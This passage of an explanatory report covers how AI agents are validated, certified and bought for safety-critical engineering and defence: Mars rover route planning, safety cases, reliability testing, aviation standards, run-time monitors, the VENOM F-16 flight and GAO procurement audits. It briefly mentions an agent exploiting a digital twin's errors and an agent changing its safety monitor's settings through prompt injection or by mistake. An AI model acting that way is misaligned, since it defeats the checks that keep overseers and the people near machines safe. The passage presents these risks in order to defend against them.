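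The barriers most closely related to validation were the agents' non-determinism and the lack of a way to qualify them, meaning to establish that they are fit for their purpose. A safety-regulated company at level 2 built an experimental set of agents that broke malfunction scenarios into parts, judged how severe each one was and produced a table of requirements. Its safety work required documented limits on how a tool behaves, which the company could not supply for a system whose output varied. Certification standards formalise such requirements. Some participants also said that, on complex or niche tasks, writing the code themselves was faster than checking the agent's version line by line.

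Data confidentiality was the remaining barrier. Companies that could not send data outside the company ran smaller models on their own machines and found them less capable than large cloud models.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues call the combined effect a capability–deployment verification gap, and divide it into information asymmetry and qualification absence. Information asymmetry means the agent lacks some of the knowledge that determines whether its output is right. Qualification absence means the company has no automated way to check, at the scale it needs, that the output does what people intended. Fixing one without the other achieves little, because an agent with every relevant document can still misread them, and an automatic checker cannot judge an output against a requirement that nobody gave it. People did the final checking at all five companies at level 2 or 3, and one safety-regulated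 company required two reviewers for code. Participants saw this review as a bottleneck, and it requires more work as agents produce more.

The study supports the idea that companies can have agents that work in experiments and still be unable to use them, but it does not show how common this is. The researchers recruited through professional networks, which favours companies already interested in AI, and relied on participants' accounts instead of watching the work. One person spoke for each of four large companies, where practice may differ between departments. The questions varied with the company's level, which makes the levels harder to compare, and companies in the researchers' industrial partnership partly funded the study. All of the cases concern software engineering. Running a production line or a spacecraft may involve different barriers, and probably harder ones, since software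 can at least be tested before anyone uses it.

### The drives on Mars

The AI-planned drives of Perseverance in December 2025 are an example of validation working well. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), human drivers normally plan a route by studying images and terrain data, then setting waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart. Waypoints are fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Between them, the rover relies on AutoNav, which can detect terrain only a short distance ahead.

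For the drives of 8 and 10 December, engineers gave this planning to Anthropic's Claude. According to Anthropic's own account, *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers first had to gather data and lessons from years of driving and supply them to the model, because a single prompt was not enough. Claude then analysed images from HiRISE, a camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, along with data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples and joined ten-metre segments into a route. It then criticised and revised its own waypoints before writing the commands in Rover Markup Language, which is designed for Mars rovers.

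Engineers ran the commands through a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the rover. They checked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands were compatible with the flight software and to predict the rover's position and any hazards. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route into shorter segments. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

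Two successful plans are very little evidence of Claude's reliability. They are compatible with a true success rate of 22%, and the 500,000 variables describe those two plans, not 500,000 separate trials. But the engineers did not need to know how often Claude fails, because they validated each plan before using it. Most bad plans would have taken some of their time on Earth and left the rover unharmed. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that working this way will halve route-planning time. Neither account gives measured times.

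The simulator made Claude's work unusually easy to validate. JPL already used it every day to check plans written by people, so nobody had to build it or persuade the mission to trust it. Claude's output was in a language the simulator could run, and everyone agreed that a good result meant the rover arriving safely. AutoNav gave some further protection during the drive.

The engineers were still needed despite the simulation. According to Anthropic, ground-level images led them to change the route at the ripples. A simulator can only predict hazards that its terrain model contains, and sand is a serious hazard for a rover. In 2009 Perseverance's predecessor Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

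### Requirements analysis, a task without a simulator

Before engineers design a spacecraft or a vehicle, they turn the customer's needs, the regulations and the lessons of earlier projects into hundreds or thousands of requirements, such as how long a battery must last in the cold. They then look for conflicts and omissions. An agent could draft such a list in an afternoon, but checking it is much harder than checking a route on Mars.

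The worst mistakes in an agent's list of requirements are omissions. A reviewer can find every line sensible without noticing that none covers, for example, a stuck valve. To confirm that the list is complete, the reviewer has to go back to the sources and repeat much of the analysis, which uses up most of the time the agent saved. No program can run the list and report an error either. Engineers may not discover an omission until they test the finished hardware.

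The interview study is consistent with this, since most of the uses that companies reported were close to code, where compilers, tests and logs catch at least some errors. One safety-regulated company tried Graph-RAG, which retrieves documents through a map of how they relate, to search across requirements, architecture, regulations and code. It found more than an ordinary search did, but staff had to set the boundaries of the map in advance for each use. Even with better retrieval, somebody still has to judge whether the requirements the agent derives from the documents are correct and complete.

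An agent can be partly tested on a finished project whose engineers later discovered omissions in its early documents. Testers could give the agent those documents and count how many of the omissions it finds. This would quickly reveal a poor agent, but a good score would be less conclusive because the next project may go wrong in a way that no earlier one did.

### Remedies and their limits

For machines, the obvious remedy is to build more digital twins. The US Army's test command already models its vehicle ranges digitally, and its officials told GAO that they can run far more repetitions this way than on a physical range, including in weather the range may not have that day. An agent that needs thousands of trials could get them from a twin. But somebody has to check the twin against the real machine and update it as the machine wears or its owner modifies it. An agent tuned against a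 twin may also learn to exploit the twin's errors. The cost is easiest to justify for an expensive machine that will run for years or for a fleet of identical ones, and harder for a small factory with thirty different machines.

Freezing the model version prevents model updates from invalidating the test evidence. An organisation can do this by running a downloadable model on its own computers, or by getting a vendor to agree in the contract to keep an old version available. One company in the interview study needed old versions so that it could reproduce earlier results. However, an organisation that freezes the model misses improvements, including fixes for weaknesses that attackers have since discovered. A frozen model's output can still vary between runs, and testers still have to repeat some tests when the factory changes, including the documents, code or sensors that the agent works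 with.

Organisations can also keep the task small and check each result before the next step starts. An experiment by Zhao shows why this may help. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple calculations and scored the first 24 steps. When the task ended there, 697 of 800 runs got all 24 right. When the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task, only 573 did, mainly because the lists of numbers in the prompt were longer. A second model showed a larger drop. But when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to about the level of the short task. These were small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier agents. Still, testing a step on its own may overstate how well an agent does it in the middle of a long job.

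Dividing the work has limits too. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed only about 90% of the time, unless something catches errors between steps. Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so cutting a 23-minute task into ten pieces could help far less than the constant-rate formula predicts. Even if every piece looks right, the whole can still be wrong, for instance because two agents assumed different units.

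In December 2025, GAO urged the US Department of Defense to test weapons earlier and more often. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the department's rules with four practices of leading companies: involving testers from the start, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins, and asking users for feedback throughout. The rules partly reflected these practices for software and urgent purchases, but largely did not for the two purchasing routes that receive most of the money for weapons. GAO also found no sign of the practices in the plans of eight weapon programmes it examined. The testing rules did not specify whether government testers should have access to the digital twins that contractors build. Air Force testers told GAO that, historically, they did not usually share findings until the final report was signed, so problems took longer to reach the people who could fix them.

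GAO's advice was about weapons in general, but it suits agents especially well. The department expected its 79 major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. A single large test at the end of such a programme would come too late to influence the choice of a model, and its results would soon be out of date. If testers build a set of trials early and automate the scoring, they can rerun them whenever the vendor releases a new version. This works only for the parts of the task that a machine can score, and even frequent testing will miss failures too rare to appear in a few hundred runs.

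GAO also warns against blaming the tests for delays. Programmes often start with unrealistic plans, and testing only reveals the problems. More frequent tests would reveal them sooner but would not improve the plans. It is uncertain how well commercial firms' methods work for equipment that an enemy will try to defeat.

The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part. The Navy rejected one, which would have required its testers to plan for continuous feedback from users. As of March 2026, GAO listed all 13 as open. The office that oversees operational testing had been ordered to cut its staff. The Air Force expected to finish revising its testing policy by the end of 2026 and the Army by the end of 2027. The department's revised acquisition policies are due by January 2028, by which time developers will have released several more generations of models.

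## Safety assurance of a system that contains an agent

An agent can do its task well on average and still be unsafe. Suppose an agent controls an oven that hardens glue in aircraft panels, and it produces a good panel in 2,997 of 3,000 trial runs. That is an excellent validation result, but no plant could use the agent if one of the three failures set the oven on fire. Even if all three were harmless, the trials would be weak evidence about the risk of fire, because a plant that runs the oven 20 times a day completes 3,000 runs in five months.

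Safety assurance starts from the possible harms instead of the task. Engineers list what could go wrong, decide how rare each kind of harm must be, and have to justify their confidence that each is at least that rare.

### A safety case for the oven

In several industries, including nuclear power and railways, engineers set out this reasoning in a safety case, a document that connects a claim about safety to evidence by means of an argument. A small one for the oven might contain:

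- Claim: the agent will cause a fire less than once in 1,000 years.
- Argument: the glue ignites only above 300 °C. A separate thermostat cuts the power at 220 °C, and the agent cannot change its setting. A fire therefore requires the agent to overheat the oven and the thermostat to fail on the same occasion. The agent overheats the oven less than once a year, and the thermostat fails less than once in every 1,000 times the oven needs it.
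- Evidence: laboratory measurements of the ignition temperature, an inspection of the wiring, the maker's test records for the thermostat, and a log of the agent's commands.

Setting out the argument lets reviewers look for weak points. One reviewer might ask whether the agent could start a fire below 220 °C, for example by running the oven for days until the insulation breaks down. Another might ask what happens when the plant switches to a new glue. If the agent then overheated the oven every day, the same thermostat would allow a fire about every three years.

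A safety case is of little use without such criticism. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

### How much testing a safety claim needs

The log of commands has to support the claim that the agent overheats the oven less than once a year, and a year of good behaviour is not enough. If dangerous failures happen at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, testers must continue until a system with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

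e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

The oven's testers need three years without a single case of overheating. If one occurs, they need about 4.7 years in total. Stricter targets soon become impractical:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 3 hours |
| 1 in 10 million per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
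| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

Civil aviation regulators set a target of one in a billion for failures that could destroy an airliner. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the classic argument that no feasible amount of testing can establish such a rate. Their calculation used a slightly different measure, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that reliable would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure.

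They also examined two methods that seem to avoid the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it is found and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

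Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version is wrong once in a million inputs and their errors are independent, two will be wrong on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Majority voting among AI agents would probably have the same weakness, since developers train different models on much of the same text.

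Agents are easier to test in parallel than the systems of 1993 because a model is easy to copy. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive machine. A million simulated ovens would complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. But those hours count only if the simulator produces dangerous situations as often as the real world does, and confirming that to one part in a billion is about as hard as the original problem.

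Systems that make few decisions are also easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that one computer could complete the testing for the strictest target in 1.3 years if the system made one decision a day and each decision took a tenth of a second to test. The same testing would take almost 8,000 years for an agent that needed ten minutes per decision.

Testing is still worthwhile for less demanding targets. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk. But *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) describes the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest".

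Certifiers who cannot measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate have to rely on indirect evidence. They examine the development process, because careful work leaves fewer faults, and the architecture, because a good design limits the harm that a remaining fault can do.

### Where learned models do not fit existing standards

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, classifies software into five levels by the effect of a failure, from A, where it could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it would not affect safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives and level D software 26. Developers refine written requirements in stages into source code, and keep records that link the requirements to the code and the tests. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

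Learned models do not fit this process. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains why. Engineers normally design software from explicit knowledge, in a form that others can read and trace to a function. A model gets its behaviour from data, so people cannot directly understand its design or trace its inner workings to a requirement. Code coverage is also a poor guide to how thoroughly a model has been tested. The program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a few inputs can run every line while leaving nearly all of the model's possible behaviour untested.

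A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools that developers use. A tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. An aircraft maker can therefore let an agent write flight software without qualifying the agent, as long as engineers verify the code as thoroughly as if a person had written it. To skip that verification, the company would have to qualify the agent, which for the most critical software is nearly as demanding as certifying flight software. The cost of verification limits how much a company saves by using an agent as an engineering tool.

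Other industries have similar difficulties. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics in industry, has four safety integrity levels. For equipment in continuous use, the strictest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. At every level except the lowest, the standard's 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults. NASA requires the same coverage tests for safety-critical software as DO-178C does at level A. It also forbids designs in which a single software action could set off an identified hazard. Engineers can apply this rule to an agent without knowing how the agent works.

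European space projects follow the standards of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which divide software into four categories by the consequences of failure. The organisation published a handbook on machine learning in 2024, but its handbooks are only advisory. These problems did not arise for the AI-planned drives on Mars because Claude wrote commands on Earth and was not part of the rover's flight software.

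### The rules in preparation

Aviation companies want to use learned models even though they are difficult to certify. According to *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), these models can help with problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility. SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for these models, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

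The first issue will have a narrow scope. The 2025 draft covered only models that developers train on labelled examples and do not change after installation. It also excluded functions above level C, whose failure could destroy the aircraft or cause serious injuries. The committee set these limits because of the uncertainties of a new technology. A frontier agent would not qualify even for a level C function, because its developers also train the model by reinforcement learning. The committee plans to publish an analysis in June 2027 of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning.

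EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They set general standards for AI that assists people or cooperates with them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Public comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not responded to them as of September. It plans a second proposal to apply the standards to particular parts of aviation.

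In June EASA (2026) also released a draft concept paper on "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Such automation is closer to an agent acting by itself, but the paper is technical guidance, not a rule. Some companies developing cockpit AI aim for less autonomy. Ryan describes a system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps a crew compare options and leaves the decision to the pilot.

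For industry in general, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes three ways of combining AI with safety functions. AI can be part of the safety function, engineers can use AI to design the function, or a conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls. The document is a technical report and does not set requirements, but a more formal specification, TS 22440, is in preparation. The comment period for a draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

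The law for factories in Europe is also changing. The EU's AI Act sets specific duties for high-risk AI, including some AI that protects people from machines. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which removed machinery from the direct scope of those duties. The European Commission must now write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under that regulation, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

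In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the change on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. They argue that the change leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards for up to two years, and that the replacement could be weaker. The worry about a weaker replacement is reasonable, since nobody has seen the final requirements.

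The first is weaker, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk duties for products to 2 August 2028. Machinery would have been exempt from those duties until then even if it had stayed under the Act. General safety law also continues to apply, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). From 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation takes effect, a manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards from foreseeable changes a machine makes to its own behaviour. Still, a company that designs an agent-controlled machine in 2027 will have to guess at some of the requirements that will apply a year later.

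### The "certification gap" in embedded software

Embedded software runs inside a device such as a motor controller, where it must respond on time and often has to remain maintainable for a decade or more. In *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) studied how companies that write this software are adopting generative AI. They held focus groups and brainstorming sessions with ten senior experts from four companies, in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. They identified 11 emerging practices and 14 challenges from the transcripts.

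Some of the practices already make agents more useful. An engineer at the electronics company said a model becomes much better when it has access to the compiler, because it can detect and correct its own errors. Companies also keep shared instructions for the AI under version control. They still expect engineers to check the output, and a participant at the machinery company said developers have to rewrite the generated code rather than use it as is.

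Sun and Staron describe a "certification gap", in which companies lack established processes and criteria for certifying what agents produce. An engineer at the electronics company said that agentic systems need certification but that "it's unclear how to do that when models keep changing". The same company can archive a ten-year-old compiler but not the language model it uses today. An engineer at the energy company wanted to store the prompts and exact model version behind each piece of code, but had no process for it.

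This is thin evidence of a general problem. Sun and Staron write that participants raised the certification gap repeatedly, but every statement they cite for it comes from the electronics company. None of the four companies works in aerospace or defence, where certification is strictest. This study and the study of 12 companies by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues both come partly from Swedish universities and had some industry funding, so they may not be fully independent.

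Certifying code written by an agent is a different problem from certifying a device with an agent running inside it. A company that ships code written by an agent can certify the code, as the aviation rules for tools allow. It doesn't need to reproduce the agent's work ten years later if it has kept the code, the requirements and the tests, so the difficulty is mostly cost. Certifying a device that runs an agent is much harder because the agent's future behaviour is part of the product. There is no accepted way to do this for critical functions unless something outside the agent keeps it within safe limits.

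### A simple monitor around the agent

The thermostat in the oven's safety case is one such limit. Engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. A small, conventional program, the monitor, uses sensor readings to check whether each command from the learned component would take the machine outside a safe range. If not, it passes the command on. Otherwise it blocks the command or hands control to a simple backup, which might switch off a heater or bring an aircraft back to level flight.

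The monitor can be far simpler than the agent because it doesn't have to perform the task. While the agent makes the skilled decisions about how to cure a panel, for example, the monitor can check whether the temperature exceeds 220 °C with one line of code. Engineers can certify a program that small under existing standards and can sometimes prove mathematically that it meets its specification for every possible input.

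This also reduces the amount of testing needed. If the target is one accident in 100 million hours, direct tests would take 300 million hours. With a monitor, the system meets the target if the agent gives a dangerous command at most once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses at most one such command in 100,000. Testers could support the first figure with about 3,000 hours of operation without a dangerous command, and the second by giving the monitor 300,000 dangerous commands, which a computer could do in hours.

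The calculation assumes that whatever misleads the agent doesn't also disable the monitor. Butler and Finelli's warning about independence applies here. If both use the same temperature sensor and it sticks at 180 °C, the agent will keep heating and the monitor won't detect the overheating. The monitor therefore needs its own sensor. With a frontier agent, the monitor should also run on separate hardware that the agent cannot reach, because the agent might otherwise change the monitor's settings by mistake or through prompt injection.

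IEC 61508 already permits this division of labour. A plant can treat its ordinary control system as not safety-related if separate protection provides the necessary safety. The standard does not let the plant assume that such a control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, so the protection has to provide most of the risk reduction.

Fighter aircraft have carried a monitor of this kind for years, though to protect against human error. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with a system that compares their predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It needs no information about why the pilot has stopped flying properly, and it has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

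In July 2026 an AI agent flew a modified F-16 from the operational fleet at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida (Smith, 2026, *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*). The flight was part of VENOM, a programme of the Air Force and DARPA, the US defence research agency. Earlier flights had used the X-62A, an experimental aircraft. The agent is apparently a specialised flying program, not a frontier agent, but it poses much the same safety problem for engineers. Ground tests and simulations began in 2024, and the modified jets made their first airworthiness flights in June 2026, a month before the agent took control.

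According to Brigadier General James Valpiani, the DARPA programme manager, engineers left the F-16's core software unchanged. They added a kit that connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors. This helps with assurance because much of the existing evidence about the F-16's software should still apply. That software limits how sharply the aircraft can turn and how far it can raise its nose relative to the airflow. If the agent's commands pass through it as a pilot's do, the same limits apply to the agent.

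However, the main safeguard Smith describes is a test pilot, who stays in the cockpit throughout, watches the agent and can take back control with a switch. This suits a few carefully planned flights at a safe height, but it is weaker near the ground or in combat, where the pilot might have a second or two to notice a mistake and act. It also won't be available on the aircraft the research is preparing for, which are uncrewed and will fly in teams under a human pilot's direction. Those aircraft will need automatic monitors, or commanders who accept a higher risk of losing them. The flights are good evidence that engineers can add an agent to an ordinary fighter safely enough to test it, but not that an automatic monitor can replace the pilot.

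### Hazards that nobody specified

Critics of run-time assurance object that a monitor prevents only the harms its designers thought of. The oven's thermostat prevents fires, but it doesn't stop the agent from shortening the heating to save energy, which can keep the glue from fully hardening and cause a panel to come loose in flight two years later. A sequence of commands can also cause harm even when each command is safe by itself, as when an agent heats and cools the oven so often that a door seal cracks. The problem is worse with frontier agents than with older automation, because frontier agents can act in many more ways.

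Designers can guard against hazards they did not foresee by specifying what is safe instead of what is dangerous. The monitor could require each batch to follow a heating schedule that the plant has already tested, with small variations allowed. It would then reject a shortened schedule even if nobody had realised that shortening it could weaken the glue. The same approach works for a satellite if the operator lets the agent choose only from a list of tested commands, and only when the battery is above a certain charge. Regulators already certify conventional machines whose designers cannot foresee every hazard.

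This reply is convincing for physical quantities whose safe range engineers know from experience. But one purpose of the agent was to find better schedules than the plant already had, and tighter limits leave it less room to improve on what a simple program could do. Wider limits require more evidence that everything within them is safe.

For many other tasks, designers cannot specify such a range. If an agent summarises intelligence reports for a commander, the dangerous error may be an omission, which a monitor cannot detect in a summary, just as it cannot in a list of requirements. The organisation has to rely on expert reviewers or keep the agent out of decisions where an omission could be fatal.

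## Procurement and permission to operate

Even when a government office has good test results and a sound safety case for an agent, it cannot deploy the agent until someone buys it and someone else approves it for the network.

Several steps separate a model's public release from its use on a restricted network. An office writes down what it needs, which officials call the requirement. It finds the money, often in a budget drawn up a year or two earlier, and agrees a contract with the developer or a reseller. Engineers then host the model in a data centre approved for the data it will handle, and a security official authorises the system. Finally, engineers connect it to the documents, databases and software that staff use. Some steps can overlap, but engineers must host the system before security testers can examine it.

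The US Department of Defense is trying to make the budget step more flexible. From fiscal year 2028, each of its acquisition portfolios must set aside money for rapid upgrades, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Managers could then pay for a model that did not exist when they wrote the budget.

Integration is easy to neglect because the tool appears to work without it. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. At work, the official could not build agents, connect other software to GenAI.mil or use it inside an email inbox. The comparison is one person's estimate, and the models differed as well as the networks. But the official's account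 supports the suspicion that most "agents" on GenAI.mil are little more than saved instructions.

### What an authority to operate covers

An authority to operate, or ATO, is a senior US official's signed decision to accept the security risk of running a particular system on a government network. The system's owner first rates how much harm would follow if someone stole the data, altered it or made the system unavailable. That rating determines the safeguards the system needs, such as access controls and activity logs. Assessors test the safeguards and list the weaknesses that remain. The official then approves the system, approves it with conditions or refuses. An ATO commonly lasts up to three years, or for as long as the owner keeps monitoring the system to the official's satisfaction.

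The decision is about security, so an ATO does not show that an agent is good at its job. Even an agent that diagnoses every battery fault correctly needs one to run on the network. The official accepts the risk of the system as the assessors found it, so a major change, such as a new model, may require another assessment. Officials can save time through reciprocity, in which one accepts the evidence another has already reviewed.

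The Department of Defense grades cloud hosting environments by Impact Level. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok have all cleared Level 5 on GenAI.mil. Vincent explains that Level 5 is the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. Secret data must be hosted at Level 6, and Top Secret data in another, separate cloud.

Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former defence official who described preparing a model for the portal as "arduous". Staff have to find computing power, keep track of users and what each may see, and compile the data the model will use. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds this environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could break in or the model could get out.

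### Data that cannot leave the building

Most leading developers run their best models in their own data centres or those of large cloud companies. An organisation that cannot send its data there must wait for a special installation or run a model it can download.

Classified data must stay on networks approved for it, and the most sensitive networks have no connection to the internet. The developer or its cloud partner needs cleared staff and hardware inside the secure facility. According to Business Insider, Microsoft's version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies could read files but not learn from them, which kept secrets out of the model.

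American export controls treat showing a foreign national technical data about a rocket or a military satellite as an export, even if both people are in the United States. A company can often store unclassified data of this kind in an ordinary cloud if it encrypts the data from end to end and keeps the key. Such encryption does not work for a language model, because the provider's computers must decrypt the text to process it. The company therefore needs a service that only people permitted to see the data can administer.

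The limits on proprietary data usually come from contracts. A supplier that shares its process settings with an aircraft maker may forbid the aircraft maker to pass them on. Model vendors can promise to delete a customer's data and never train on it, but only some data owners accept that promise. For this reason, several companies interviewed by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues ran smaller, less capable models on their own machines.

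A weaker model is at a greater disadvantage in agentic work than in chat because small differences in accuracy compound over many steps. Suppose a cloud model gets each step right 99% of the time and a local one 97%. If every step must succeed and nothing catches errors, the cloud model completes a 30-step task 74% of the time and the local model only 40%.

Large customers can often avoid the choice. OpenAI states in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that data on the portal stays in the government's environment and does not train its public models. A ministry with three million potential users can persuade a developer to build such a system, but a parts maker with sixty employees probably cannot.

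### Thirteen purchases that GAO examined

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examines how US agencies buy AI. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, chose 13 acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. It analysed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. It also spoke to the Department of Commerce to identify the difficulties agencies faced. GAO kept the problems that most of the five agencies had raised, sorted them into six areas, and confirmed that all five agencies faced each one.

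| Challenge area | An example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Access to experts | Veterans Affairs officials struggled to set good criteria for comparing bids |
| Rights to data and intellectual property | Disaster officials could not share an AI system's damage assessments with state partners |
| Time frames and types of contract | An ordinary contract can take two years to award |
| Requirements and contract terms | Standard security clauses did not adequately protect veterans' information |
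| Testing before and after purchase | No well-defined, universal tests for AI exist yet |
| Price and overall cost | A proposal for targeting software came to about $300,000 per vehicle per year |

The two-year figure comes from senior leaders at Veterans Affairs, who said that approval alone can take up to a year. They said this pace and the rules on market research are why many agencies struggle to move from a pilot to regular use. If time horizons on METR's chart keep doubling every four months, they will grow 64-fold in two years. A requirement based on what agents could do at the start would be badly outdated by the end.

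An AI system can continue to incur large costs after the contract is signed. Officials from Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared infrastructure for AI, told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the computing and cloud services needed to keep it running. They also said that the traditional pattern of five years' development followed by maintenance does not suit AI, which needs work throughout its life. The targeting software in the table was for the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle. Licences for the whole fleet would have cost more than $500 million a year, and the Army rejected the proposal.

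The Department of Defense first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as fast as possible. As a result, officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the programme, could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables that the contracts did not define. They are now adding performance measures before awarding the next contracts.

The same officials struggled to decide which data and intellectual property rights to buy. If a vendor keeps the rights to labelled images or to a model trained on them, a competitor has to start again, and the agency may be stuck with the first vendor. The agency brought together lawyers, programme managers and contract staff for two days to work out suitable wording, but officials still wanted more training on these clauses afterwards. Maven did reach a very large number of users, so the hurried start may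 have been worth it.

Buying AI quickly can also prevent an agency from validating it. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency needed AI to help communities plan for natural disasters and could not meet their deadlines with a new contract. They used an existing contract, which did not allow them to require the vendor to test the system after the award.

GAO picked its 13 cases for variety, so the results do not represent all federal purchases, and much of the evidence is officials' own accounts. GAO did not measure how much delay each challenge caused or compare AI with ordinary software, so some of the delay may be common to all government purchases. The contracts also predate the agents of 2026, and several cover narrower AI such as facial matching.

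None of the agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from these purchases, so another office could easily repeat the disaster agency's mistake over data rights. GAO recommended that four of the agencies require staff to record these lessons, and all four agreed.

### Contracts outside the usual rules

Most US agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard contract clauses for competition, costs and oversight. Congress also lets some agencies use "other transaction" agreements, which generally fall outside those rules. The Department of Defense can use them for research, prototypes and, under certain conditions, later production. In July 2025 it awarded such agreements to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though actual spending can be far lower.

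These agreements suit companies that have rarely sold to the government. The two sides can negotiate who owns the intellectual property, and the company may not have to set up the special accounting system that some federal contracts require. The agreements may also take less time to award.

The objection is that the public loses some control over the money and the product. Standard clauses, such as those that let officials see a contractor's costs, do not apply automatically, so officials must decide which protections to ask for. GAO has previously found that this risks reducing accountability and transparency. The risk is greater for AI because agencies lack experts who would know what to ask for. Guidance from the White House budget office also suggests that agencies may need more transparency than usual when AI affects people's rights or safety.

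An ordinary contract does not guarantee accountability either, as the missing test clause in the disaster agency's contract shows. Accountability depends more on whether the buyer thinks of the right terms and has the bargaining power to get them than on the type of contract. Other transaction agreements can include strict rules on testing and data, but they do not include them by default.

### New models within 30 days

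In January 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth tried to speed up most of these steps at once. A strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), a name the Department of Defense has also used since 2025, set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The department's AI office, CDAO, must arrange this with vendors, whose ability to meet the schedule becomes "a primary procurement criterion".

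The memo also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. CDAO must measure how fast each of seven leading projects deploys its AI and report the results every month. Anyone who refuses CDAO's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. Security officials should also accept one another's authorisations more quickly. Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as intended.

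The board can set aside the department's own policies, but Congress wrote much of American procurement law, and the board cannot waive that. Waiving rules also does not create data centres or engineers with security clearances.

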